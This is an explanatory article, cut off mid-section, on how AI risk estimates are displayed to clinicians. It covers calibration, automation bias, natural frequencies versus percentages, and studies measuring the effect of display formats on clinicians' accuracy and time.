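# Presenting AI risk estimates to clinicians: probabilities, visual displays and their effect on accuracy and time

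## How an AI risk estimate reaches a clinician

Many AI systems in medicine produce a risk estimate, which is the likelihood that a patient has a condition or will develop one. The estimate is delivered through a clinical decision support system, software that gives clinicians information about a specific patient to help them make a decision. Some of these systems predate the current wave of AI. QRISK3, a British calculator, uses 21 facts about a person to estimate their chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Other systems analyse X-rays or scan hospital records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor can see the same estimate as a percentage, as the words "high risk" or as a coloured patch on a scan. Researchers test whether the format changes how often doctors are right, how much they rely on the AI and how long they take.

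### From model output to screen

In a hypothetical case, Anna, 61, arrives at an emergency department short of breath two weeks after a knee operation. The doctor considers a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Software takes Anna's age, heart rate, oxygen level, blood results and recent surgery from her electronic record and feeds them to a model, which returns a risk estimate of 0.20. The doctor may never see the estimate in that form, because a designer has made several choices about how to present it.

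The designer can show a 20% risk as a percentage, as a natural frequency (a count of people, such as "20 of 100 patients like this one"), or as a category without a number, such as "intermediate risk". If the patient later has a CT scan and a second model reads it, the software can mark the suspicious spot with a box or a heat map. It can also show reasons ("recent surgery raised the estimate"), a range (12% to 30%), or information about the system as a whole, such as which hospitals supplied the training data and how often the output is wrong. The software can show the estimate in an alert that interrupts the doctor, display it in a corner of the record, or hide it until the doctor has typed in a judgement.

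*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues design choices from 43 research papers on interfaces for health professionals. It identifies 15 kinds of information in these interfaces and sorts them into five groups: the model's inputs, its outputs, explanations, outside knowledge such as the normal range of a blood test, and facts about the task, the model and its data. It also describes 12 recurring design patterns.

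Six of the patterns concern what stands next to what. A designer can:

- plot a patient's past measurements and the forecast in one chart;
- put the model's confidence beside its prediction;
- put each factor's contribution beside its value;
- place Anna's estimate on a histogram of other patients' estimates;
- set her results against normal ranges;
- draw a curve of how the prediction changes with one factor, above a count of the patients behind each part of the curve.

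The other six concern interaction. The interface can withhold the prediction until the clinician commits to an answer, or show explanations or technical details only when the clinician clicks for them. It can let the clinician change an input and see the new estimate, link an explanation to the data it refers to, or let the clinician choose the comparison group.

The catalogue records what designers have built and why. Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 clinicians about the patterns and had 14 interface designers use them in sketches. They did not measure anyone's diagnoses, so a pattern's inclusion is not evidence that it helps.

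### What makes the number right or wrong

Suppose 1,000 patients like Anna visit the department in a year and 73 turn out to have a clot. The base rate, the share of patients in a group who have the condition, is 7.3%. Two models sort these patients into the same three groups and differ only in the percentage they assign to each group.

| Group | Patients | With a clot | Observed frequency | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate |
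|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Middle (Anna) | 150 | 30 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| High | 50 | 35 | 70% | 70% | 90% |

If the department flags everyone in the middle and high groups for a scan, it flags 200 people, including 65 of the 73 with a clot. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom a test flags, is 65/73, or 89%. Of the 927 patients without a clot, 792 are in the low group. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged, is 792/927, or 85%.

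Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives the probability that Anna has a clot if she is flagged. Among the flagged patients, 65 in 200 have a clot, about 33%, and that share depends on the base rate. In a clinic where only 1% of patients have a clot, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield about 6 clots per 100 flags.

Discrimination is how well a model or reader ranks patients with the condition above those without it. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it does not depend on where the cut-off lies. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn patient with the condition has a higher estimate than a randomly drawn patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.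 In the table, the 73 patients with a clot and the 927 without form 73 × 927 = 67,671 such pairs. The patient with the clot has the higher estimate in 55,680 of them and ties in 10,461, so the AUC is (55,680 + 5,230.5) / 67,671, or 0.90.

Both models have that AUC because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and both rank them in the same order. But Model B's percentages are wrong in every group. They add up to 152 predicted clots among the 1,000 patients, more than twice the real number. Model B is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. Model A's calibration is perfect, so 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have a clot.

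The difference matters when a doctor acts on the estimate. Suppose the doctor's decision threshold, the probability above which an action seems worthwhile, is 40% for starting blood thinners before the scan. With Model A, none of the 150 patients in the middle group gets the drug early. With Model B, all of them do, including 120 who have no clot. A pattern like Model B's can arise when a hospital where the condition is rare uses a model developed in one where it is common. A model can also have the opposite problem. If it gives every patient 7.3%, it is right on average, but its estimates are no higher for patients with a clot than for those without (AUC 0.5).

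*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that assessment should focus on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility (whether the model leads to better decisions on average). It notes that researchers report discrimination more often than calibration, although miscalibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment. How much miscalibration matters depends partly on the display, since software that only sorts a worklist just has to get the order right. A doctor who sees a percentage will reasonably take it for a frequency, so the model needs to be well calibrated if the software displays one.

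### Following the AI too much or too little

An accurate estimate does nothing until a clinician uses it, and clinicians can go wrong in two directions.

Automation bias means following an automated output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Suppose an AI misreads 20 of 100 X-rays. Doctors who read those 20 without the AI get 15 right, so most of the X-rays contain enough evidence to show that the AI is wrong. Comparable doctors who see the AI's wrong answers get 9 right, so automation bias accounts for six additional errors.

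Clinicians underweight an AI estimate when they move their judgement towards it less than its reliability warrants. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of a clot at 5% before seeing the model's estimate of 20%. Past records show that when doctors and the model disagreed like this, 17% of the patients had a clot. If the doctor then settles on 8%, they have raised their estimate by 3 percentage points, when the records supported raising it by 12.

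A display that reduces one of these errors may well increase the other. For example, a prominent warning that the AI makes mistakes could lead doctors to discount its good estimates along with its bad ones.

### What deployed systems show

In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review posted in December 2024, Gray, Page and colleagues examined what these systems give their users. They searched three databases in April 2024, screened 3,359 papers and identified 130 systems. They defined both AI and deployment broadly. Any algorithm that learns from data counted as AI, and the most common method was logistic regression, a decades-old statistical technique. A system counted as deployed if clinicians used it, if somebody had validated it in practice, or if its makers had made it publicly accessible. The review therefore describes the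 available systems better than the ones doctors routinely use.

Of the 130 systems, 63 give only a number, 31 give only a category, and 33 give both. One of the remaining three produces questions for the clinician to ask, and the output of the other two was unclear. Of the 96 systems that give a number, 71 give a probability. Most of the 64 that give a category use risk levels such as low and high.

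Just over half of the systems (68) give a probability, such as "0.7" or "70%", with no other expression of uncertainty. Gray and colleagues cite six systems that use natural frequencies and another six that put a confidence interval around a probability or score. A percentage alone can also be unclear about what it refers to. For example, the 30.9% given by one sleep apnoea tool could refer to patients, nights or sleeping time.

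The typical system in the review shows the doctor a probability, but its developers have mainly shown that it ranks patients well by risk. For 96 of the systems, developers reported a receiver operating characteristic curve or its AUC, while calibration plots were among the less common measures. Displays do not seem to have changed much since the review. *CURE-AI*, a design framework published in November 2026, describes current systems as frequently relying on static probabilities, confidence intervals, error bars and heat maps.

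### Imaging products in the United States

US rules tie the output of software that reads medical images to its intended use. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. Many of these devices do not show a risk estimate. Almost 400 are scanners and other imaging machines, where the AI typically performs tasks such as reducing image noise. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* lists four types of product whose output concerns disease.

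| Type | Rule (product codes) | What reaches the clinician | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | § 892.2080 (QAS, QFM) | A flag or alert for the whole case | Reading urgent scans sooner |
| Detection | § 892.2070 (MYN) | Marks on suspicious places | Overlooking fewer findings |
| Diagnosis | § 892.2060 (POK) | Information about a lesion, such as a score or category | Judging how suspicious a lesion is |
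| Detection and diagnosis | § 892.2090 (QBS, QDQ) | Marks together with a score or category | Finding lesions and judging them |

Triage software shows clinicians the least about the AI's risk estimate. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes how images that the AI labels positive move up the radiologist's reading queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines such a device as giving no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification", so a stroke team receives an alert without a percentage. Alshahrani found 86 authorisations under the main triage code.

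Products that do show more can differ widely in what they display. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* used Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a commercial mammography system that lays a heat map over suspicious regions and adds an abnormality score from 0 to 100. This is a confidence score, which is higher when the model rates an abnormality as more likely but may not be calibrated. The study counted scores above 10 as positive because that cut-off gave about 90% sensitivity in the system's tuning data, meaning it caught about nine in ten of the cancers there. Sensitivity does not measure how many women with a score of 10 have cancer.

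The X-ray software in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* shows readers a label instead of its confidence figure. The label is "DOUBT" when the figure exceeds 0.10 and "YES" when it exceeds 0.90, so findings at 0.11 and 0.89 both appear as "DOUBT".

Products vary in how much they have been tested with clinicians. eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires results showing that the device improves readers' performance, and a label that describes the outputs and the intended reading protocol. Across radiology, such tests are rare. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) reviewed the summary documents of 717 devices authorised up to June 2024 and found that 56 (8%) had been tested with a human operator and 33 (5%)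 had been tested prospectively.

In April 2026, the FDA refused a request from makers of detection, diagnosis and triage software for a partial exemption from premarket review. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency's reasons included variable performance and the risk of false results. But a test can satisfy the diagnosis rule by showing that readers do better with the product, so it does not have to compare different ways of displaying the output.

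### How researchers measure the effect of a display

Most of the evidence on that comparison comes from three kinds of study. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same set of images under different conditions, for example with and without a heat map. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, health authorities often expect a fully crossed design with many readers and many cases. In this design, every reader reads every case in every condition, so different groups of doctors can't account for a difference between displays. The researchers know the true diagnosis, usually from biopsy or follow-up. But the setting is less realistic than a clinic, because the set normally contains far more disease, nobody interrupts the readers, and no patient suffers from a mistake. A reader study can therefore show that one display works better than another on those images, but it is weak evidence about how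 many cancers a screening service will find.

A vignette study replaces images with written, usually invented, patient cases. It is cheap, so hundreds of clinicians can take part. The researcher controls everything, including when the AI is wrong. Vignettes are therefore well suited to studying automation bias, since a natural sample of a decent AI's output would contain too few errors to analyse. However, whoever writes the case has already decided which facts about the patient matter. The study records what clinicians say they would do, and the time they spend reading a case is a poor guide to the time they would take on a ward.

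Field trials test the software in real care by comparing patients, clinicians or whole wards with and without it, ideally assigned at random. Only they can show effects on treatment and on patients' health, and they give the most believable figures for time. They are much worse at isolating the effect of the display, because the model, the alert, the staff training and the wording on the screen usually arrive together, and any of them may explain an improvement in outcomes. A trial can isolate the display by giving both groups the same model and varying only the screen. It is also harder in a field trial to establish which patients have the condition, because it may go undetected in those who are not tested.

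In all three designs, the simplest outcome is accuracy, measured as the clinician's sensitivity and specificity, or as an AUC if clinicians state probabilities. Accuracy alone can leave out a lot. Suppose clinicians answer yes or no on 100 cases and the AI is right on 80.

With display X, clinicians agree with 76 of the AI's 80 correct outputs and 14 of its 20 incorrect ones, so they get 76 + 6 = 82 of the 100 cases right. With display Y, they agree with 66 of the correct outputs and only 4 of the incorrect ones, and get 66 + 16 = 82 right. Accuracy is the same, although clinicians accept more of the AI's errors with display X. If the system moves to a hospital where the AI is right on only 60 cases in 100 and the agreement rates hold, accuracy drops to 69% with display X but stays near 82% with display Y. Careful studies therefore report agreement with correct and incorrect outputs separately.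 They also need readings without any AI, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone.

Time per case needs to be reported alongside these figures. A display that adds two percentage points of accuracy and doubles the reading time may be worth using for a biopsy decision but not for routine screening.

Many studies also ask clinicians whether they liked, understood or trusted a display. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies of AI explanations and note that most work in the field measures understanding, trust and performance, but with no agreed framework. Clinicians' ratings are useful because clinicians may switch off a tool they dislike, but they cannot replace measures of performance. High trust is dangerous when the AI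 is wrong, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish that case from one where the AI is right.

People are also poor at judging what influenced their decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful clinicians rated the AI's explanations and how much those explanations influenced their decisions.

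## What a displayed percentage refers to and how to write it

A risk percentage is clear only if the reader knows which event it refers to, over what period, in which group of patients, and what information the model used to calculate it. Many displays leave out some of this. For example, BASH-GN is an online questionnaire for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep. When Gray and colleagues entered the details of a 54-year-old woman with high blood pressure who weighs 90 kg and snores as loudly as people talk, it returned "30.9%" and "low risk". The percentage could refer to patients, nights or sleeping time.

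If the figure is a share of her nights or of her sleeping time, she certainly has sleep apnoea and only its severity is uncertain. If it means 31% of similar patients have sleep apnoea on at least some nights, she probably doesn't have it.

### What BASH-GN's 31% means

In *BASH-GN*, the tool's developers, Huo, Quan and colleagues (2022), trained the model on 2,886 people aged 40 and over from a community study, each recorded for one night while sleeping at home. They counted anyone with at least 15 breathing interruptions an hour as a case and everyone else as a non-case. Because the model had only one night and one yes-or-no label per person, it cannot estimate a share of nights or of sleeping time.

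The remaining reading, about similar patients, gets the event slightly wrong. Gray and colleagues suggest rewording the output as 31 of 100 similar patients having sleep apnoea "on at least some nights". This is much clearer than "30.9%", but it understates how common the disorder is. Between 5 and 15 breathing interruptions an hour is mild sleep apnoea, and Huo and colleagues grouped mild cases with the healthy, so some of the other 69 would have a mild form. A more faithful wording would be: "Of 100 people aged 40 or over who give these six answers, about 31 would have 15 or more breathing interruptions an hour in a one-night sleep study." Even that is true only if the model is well calibrated, and the performance figures in the paper measure discrimination, not calibration (an AUC of 0.78 in held-out participants and 0.76 in a second cohort).

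The group a percentage refers to matters because 47% of the people in the training data were cases. Among patients already referred for suspected apnoea, those who give the same six answers might have the condition more or less often, and Huo and colleagues say the tool still needs testing in clinical populations.

As for the information used, BASH-GN asks only about body mass index (BMI), sex, neck size, snoring, blood pressure and age. It applies logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers and converts the total into a probability. The published weights for people with several risk factors reproduce the woman's result:

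- the starting value is −6.772;
- high blood pressure adds 0.169 and her snoring adds 0.371;
- a BMI of 37 adds 37 × 0.063 = 2.33;
- an age of 54 adds 54 × 0.026 = 1.40;
- a neck of 24 cm adds 24 × 0.071 = 1.70.

The total is about −0.79, and 1/(1 + e^0.79) is 0.31. However, a neck of 24 cm is remarkably thin. With the training-data average of 38 cm, the same woman would get 55%, above the tool's 42.7% cut-off for "high risk". A doctor who sees only "30.9%" cannot tell that it depends on an odd measurement.

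BASH-GN concerns a current condition, so the time period is easy to overlook, but a percentage for a future condition needs one. *Development and Usability of ADappt* (van Maurik, Visser and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dutch web tool for memory clinics, designed with clinicians and patients. The tool estimates the probability that someone with mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's dementia. For a fictional 67-year-old woman who scored 28 on a standard 30-point memory and thinking test, it gives 13% within one year and 47% within three. A display showing only "dementia risk: 47%" would omit the period, which a doctor needs to plan the woman's next appointment.

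Van Maurik and colleagues then added the results of the woman's brain scan and spinal fluid tests, which were normal, and both percentages fell sharply. The earlier figures weren't mistakes. She belongs to the group of women with her age and test score, of whom 47% may well progress within three years, and also to the subset with normal results, of whom far fewer do. A patient's probability therefore depends on what the model has been given about her, and two calibrated models can give the same person different percentages on the same day.

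### Numbers that look like probabilities

Some figures on clinical screens look like a probability of disease but mean something else. One example is a relative risk, which compares the patient's risk with that of another person or group. QRISK3 shows a ten-year percentage and also a relative risk, which is the patient's risk divided by that of a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnicity. A relative risk of 2 could mean that the patient's risk is 2% instead of 1%, or 40% instead of 20%, and only the second patient is likely to need much attention.

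Relative figures also tend to impress people more. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format*, a trial protocol, summarises an earlier systematic review by the same team, in which health professionals, policy-makers and consumers perceived a treatment's benefit as misleadingly larger when they saw the relative reduction in risk than when they saw the absolute one. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a randomised vignette study by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, clinicians judged patients' prognosis with the help of a machine learning model. Absolute predictions improved their accuracy more than predictions expressed only relative to a reference. Neither changed the main decisions in the study, whether to refer patients to palliative care and whether to plan for future care.

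A rank or score only puts patients in order. Suppose a model ranks a patient above 88% of all patients for risk of a rare disease. If the disease is rare enough, most patients in the top 12% don't have it, even though a rank that high sounds alarming.

A model's confidence in its own label is different again, because its meaning depends on the label. If a model with two possible answers gives a 31% probability of sleep apnoea, "apnoea, 31%" and "no apnoea, confidence 69%" are the same result. BASH-GN's "30.9%" beside "low risk" could therefore be misread in a fourth way, as meaning that the tool is only 31% sure the risk is low. Naming the event next to the number ("moderate or severe apnoea: 31%") would prevent this.

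### Working out what a flag is worth

Some systems flag patients without giving a percentage, and their documentation lists sensitivity and specificity. The doctor then has to work out the probability that a flagged patient is ill. If 2% of patients have a disease, and the software flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, that probability is about 16%.

In percentages, the answer requires Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

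(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 = 0.155

The same facts can be written as natural frequencies. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients. Of the 116 patients it flags, 18 (about 16%) are ill.

The second version is easier because the counts already include the base rate. There are so many healthy patients that even a 10% false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones. In the percentage version, the reader has to multiply each rate by the size of its group, and people often skip that step and answer "90%".

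Health professionals often misjudge the probability of disease after a test result. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies of health professionals and students. In the 13 studies that reported how many participants worked out the probability of disease correctly, between 0% and 61% did so, and most participants overestimated it after a positive result. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, stated in percentages. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants were wrong. Participants also rated how certain they were, and on average confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones among both physicians and students.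 Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, though the sample of physicians was small.

All five studies in the Whiting review that compared formats found more accurate answers with counts (natural frequencies) than with percentages, and in two of them participants spent about 25% more time on the percentage version. One randomised trial in the review also tested graphics, and adding a graphic to percentages improved accuracy more than switching to natural frequencies did. In that trial, 23% of answers were correct with percentages alone, 48% with natural frequencies alone, 68% with percentages and a graphic, and 73% with natural frequencies and a graphic.

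Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, measured accuracy and time in 111 medical students. Each student solved four problems, each in a different format. A tree diagram splits the patients into ill and healthy, then splits each group by test result.

| Format | Correct answers | Median time, all answers | Median time, correct answers |
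|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages in text | 6% | 4 min 36 s | 9 min 59 s |
| Percentages in a tree | 22% | 5 min 0 s | 5 min 47 s |
| Counts in text | 42% | 4 min 36 s | 4 min 13 s |
| Counts in a tree | 60% | 2 min 56 s | 2 min 55 s |

The ten-minute figure is rough because it is based on only about seven correct answers. The count tree was both the most accurate format and the fastest, which is unusual because an aid that improves accuracy often takes longer to use. Still, three minutes is a long time to spend on one number in a clinic.

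Natural frequencies become awkward when a second test follows. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared them with odds in 167 medical and 162 psychology students. The disease affected 10 people in 1,000, so the odds were 10 to 990. A positive result had a likelihood ratio of 8, meaning that it multiplied the odds by 8. One positive test therefore gives odds of 80 to 990, and a second, independent one gives 640 to 990, or about 39%. For one test, 36.2% of students were right with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. For two tests in a row, 4.9% were right with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. Since at least 89% of students failed the two-test problem in either format, there is good reason to let software do the multiplication.

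### The Ben-Shlomo trial

Most of these studies test only arithmetic. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, also asked what doctors would do. In 2012 they recruited doctors through a large British online network and analysed data from 874 participants, mostly hospital consultants and junior doctors.

Every doctor read about Debbie, a 35-year-old who might have "Green syndrome", an invented disease. Untreated, it carries a 5% risk of needing a wheelchair within 20 years. An effective drug costs £30,000 and causes hair loss in 30% of patients and jaundice in 10%. A brain biopsy would make the diagnosis nearly certain but could harm her. The vignette set the doctor's initial estimate that Debbie had the disease at 50%. A new blood test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% came back positive.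 The doctors had to estimate the new probability that she had the disease and choose between treating, not treating and ordering the biopsy.

Ben-Shlomo and colleagues randomly assigned each doctor to one of four displays of the test's accuracy:

- **Text summary.** A short paragraph gave the sensitivity, the specificity and the two likelihood ratios (6 for a positive result and 0.44 for a negative one).
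- **Fagan's nomogram.** The same text came with a chart of three vertical scales. The reader draws a straight line from the initial probability through the likelihood ratio and reads the new probability off the third scale.
- **Probability-modifying plot.** Here the text came with a graph that has the initial probability along the bottom and the new probability up the side. One curve is for a positive result and another for a negative one, so the reader goes up from 50% to the "positive" curve and then across.
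- **Natural frequency tree.** The text came with a tree of 1,000 patients like Debbie. Of these, 500 have the disease and 300 of them test positive; of the 500 without it, 50 test positive.

The correct answer is 300/350, or 86%.

| Display | Doctors | Correct probability | Treat | Biopsy | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary | 255 | 11.8% | 55.7% | 31.0% | 12.2% |
| Fagan's nomogram | 194 | 25.8% | 57.7% | 28.9% | 12.4% |
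| Probability-modifying plot | 218 | 39.9% | 65.1% | 26.2% | 7.3% |
| Natural frequency tree | 207 | 35.3% | 64.3% | 26.6% | 8.7% |

All three graphics increased the share of correct answers, and the plot more than tripled it, but most doctors still answered incorrectly with every display. In the tree group, 84% correctly identified 300 as the number of patients with a positive test who had the disease, but only 35% gave the right probability. To get it, they had to add 300 and 50 and divide 300 by the sum, so printing "300 of 350 (86%)" at the bottom of the tree would probably have helped many of them answer correctly.

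The effect on management was smaller. The odds of choosing treatment were 1.49 times as high with the plot as with text alone (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.16) and 1.43 times as high with the tree (0.98 to 2.08), so the result for the tree is compatible with no effect. The nomogram made little difference (odds ratio 1.09, 0.75 to 1.58). Doctors who chose treatment had estimated Debbie's probability at 81% on average, compared with 71% for those who chose biopsy and 54% for those who chose no treatment.

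Ben-Shlomo and colleagues conclude that the displays changed decisions by improving the doctors' estimates. When they adjusted for each doctor's estimate, the plot's odds ratio fell to 0.99, which fits that explanation well. The tree's odds ratio fell only to 1.28, so most of its apparent effect remained, and the intervals are too wide to tell whether the tree worked in some other way. The trial also cannot show that more treatment was better, because the vignette had no correct choice.

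The trial's fixed 50% base rate is a more serious limitation when applying its results to AI. When half the patients are ill, ignoring the base rate does little harm. At the 2% base rate in the earlier example, a patient with the same positive test would have an 11% chance of disease (12 of 110 people who test positive), and a doctor who ignored the base rate would be badly wrong. Much screening software is used at base rates near 2%. The trial's volunteers were also probably more interested in the subject than most doctors.

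The trial compared aids for calculating a probability, and no group saw the answer. Such aids matter when software gives only a flag and the doctor must work out the probability. A model that outputs a calibrated "16%" has already done that calculation, so the large gains from frequency trees are not evidence that a doctor will understand "16 of 100" better than "16%".

### Percentages, counts, icons and words

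That narrower question is harder to answer because researchers define "natural frequencies" differently. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for linked counts from one pool of patients, like the 18 and the 98 above, and calls a lone "16 in 100" a rate. Many other researchers use "natural frequencies" for both.

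There is little evidence on how clinicians interpret a single figure. *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* summarises a review which found that people understood "15 out of 100" better than "15%", but the participants included both professionals and the public. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 161 articles, all on patients and other lay people. They found strong evidence that "10%" and "10 in 100" seem equally large and cause equal concern, and that "1 in 10" seems larger than either. If doctors react the same way, which the review did not examine, software should avoid the "1 in X" form, or at least not use it for some patients and percentages for others. A single finding suggests that extra digits make a risk feel larger, so "30.9%" might worry people more than "31%". BASH-GN's decimal place also implies more precision than a six-item questionnaire can offer.

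An icon array draws the count, typically as 100 small figures with some coloured in. QRISK3 includes one. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review about telling patients their risk of broken bones, icon arrays help people keep the unaffected majority in mind. The array must show that majority to have this effect, and Ancker and colleagues found that arrays showing only the affected people change how large a risk seems. In an experiment on health information for patients, *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (2025) found that icon arrays supported accurate estimates and decisions. Participants were less accurate when two charts were only placed side by side than when the difference between them was also drawn.

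Recommendations for clinicians often rely on research on patients and the public. *Knowledge translation of prediction rules*, for example, cites such research when it advises explaining prediction rules to health professionals with natural frequencies and population diagrams. It is reasonable to guess that the findings apply to clinicians too, but doctors read far more risk estimates than patients do, and a diagram of 100 figures takes up a lot of screen space to show one number.

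Words such as "unlikely", "possible" and "rare" take up the least space but give the least information. Van Maurik and colleagues advise against using them alone because people interpret them so differently. One doctor may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, so if the decision threshold for a scan is 10%, they will treat the same patient differently. In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, an interview study about depression, some GPs nevertheless thought that broad categories would keep conversations with patients from becoming confusing. A GP who is shown 31% can still put it into plain words for the patient, but can't work out the number from "possible".

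### What clinicians asked for in ADappt

The design of ADappt shows that clinicians' preferences can differ from the advice on presenting risks to patients. Van Maurik and colleagues held a two-hour focus group with seven neurologists and a geriatrician, using examples from heart disease and breast cancer tools. The clinicians preferred plain percentages to a risk table or a bar chart, because they couldn't take in the charts at a glance. They also wanted to see confidence intervals and to know how the models were built and how well they perform, so the designers added a link to the paper describing the models.

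ADappt's printed summary for patients states the risk as a count out of 100 and adds either a bar chart or an icon array, since patients differed over which they preferred. In a separate panel, clinicians suggested a line chart of risk over time. The designers rejected this because the models are valid for only three years and readers might extend the line beyond that. Patients found the estimate of their risk before test results confusing and sometimes daunting, so the designers removed it from the printout. They kept it on the clinician's screen, where it shows how much the tests changed the estimate.

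The focus group recorded the preferences of eight people, and nobody checked whether percentages helped them judge risks more accurately. Another 24 people tried a prototype at a conference and rated its user-friendliness at 8.3 out of 10 and reliability at 6.4, and 58% said they would use the final version. In a later pilot at five clinics, only three clinicians used the tool in daily practice. Some clinicians said they had no time to open it during a consultation, which supports the focus group's main point that the figure has to be readable at a glance.

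### One patient and a hundred

Gray and colleagues recommend natural frequencies but also raise an objection to them. "Out of 100 patients like this one, 31 have the disease" describes a group, so it may lead the doctor to think about what is best on average for those 100 people, although the decision is about one patient.

The objection has some force. A doctor might reason that 69 of the 100 don't need a sleep study and so send nobody, even though this woman drives a lorry and would be dangerous at the wheel if she had apnoea. But that doctor would be weighing the consequences wrongly. The woman's job makes a missed diagnosis worse for her than for most people, so a lower probability should be enough to justify the test, and the 31% estimate doesn't need to change.

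A bare percentage also refers to a group. BASH-GN's "30.9%" comes from the same 2,886 people whether or not the screen mentions them, and leaving them out makes the figure look more personal than it is. A count at least prompts the doctor to ask how those people resemble the patient. For Anna, the patient with a possible lung clot and a 20% estimate, the screen could show "20%" with this line underneath: "Of 100 patients with the same age, heart rate, oxygen level, blood results and recent surgery, about 20 have a clot now." Her doctor can still read the number at a glance, and the line gives the event, the period and the information used. If the doctor knows that Anna never took the blood thinners she was given after her operation, the line makes it clear that the estimate doesn't include this. It also makes it clear that the estimate already includes the surgery, so the doctor shouldn't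 raise the figure for it again.

No study described here has tested whether doctors use such a line in that way. They might ignore it, or use it to dismiss an estimate they dislike by arguing that their patient is different from the other 99.

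## How clinicians combine a displayed probability with their own judgement

As in Anna's surgery, clinicians who see an AI's estimate usually have their own view, based partly on the same evidence. How they should combine the two depends on how much evidence the two share.

### The ideal rule and why it is hard to follow

For two independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem in odds is:

final odds = base-rate odds × clinician's likelihood ratio × AI's likelihood ratio

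Suppose 10% of the patients who have a chest X-ray at a hospital have pneumonia, odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For one patient, the doctor estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia and the AI estimates 80%. The doctor's 30% is odds of 0.429, which is 3.86 times the base-rate odds, so the doctor's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3.86. The AI's 80% is odds of 4, which gives a likelihood ratio of 36. Multiplying the base-rate odds by both ratios gives final odds of 0.111 × 3.86 × 36 = 15.4, or a probability of about 94%.

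The answer is higher than both estimates because both are well above the base rate. Each estimate therefore reflects some evidence of pneumonia, and two separate pieces of evidence are stronger than one.

The calculation only works if the evidence really is separate. Whether it is depends on what the doctor knows:

- The doctor has heard about the patient's cough and fever but hasn't looked at the X-ray, and the AI uses only the X-ray. The evidence is more or less separate, so 94% is about right.
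- The doctor has looked only at the X-ray and noticed a faint shadow, which is one of several features behind the AI's estimate. The doctor has nothing to add, so the answer stays at 80%. Going up to 94% would count the shadow twice.
- The doctor has read the X-ray as thoroughly as the AI and also knows from an old scan that the shadow is a scar. Now the AI has nothing to add, and the answer is 30%.

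A clinician could therefore be justified in reaching 94%, 80% or 30% from the same two numbers. Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and the displayed percentage doesn't show where.

### Radiologists with and without the AI's estimates

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists combine an AI's probability estimates with their own judgement. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 Stanford patients. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image. The radiologists read the X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and with both.

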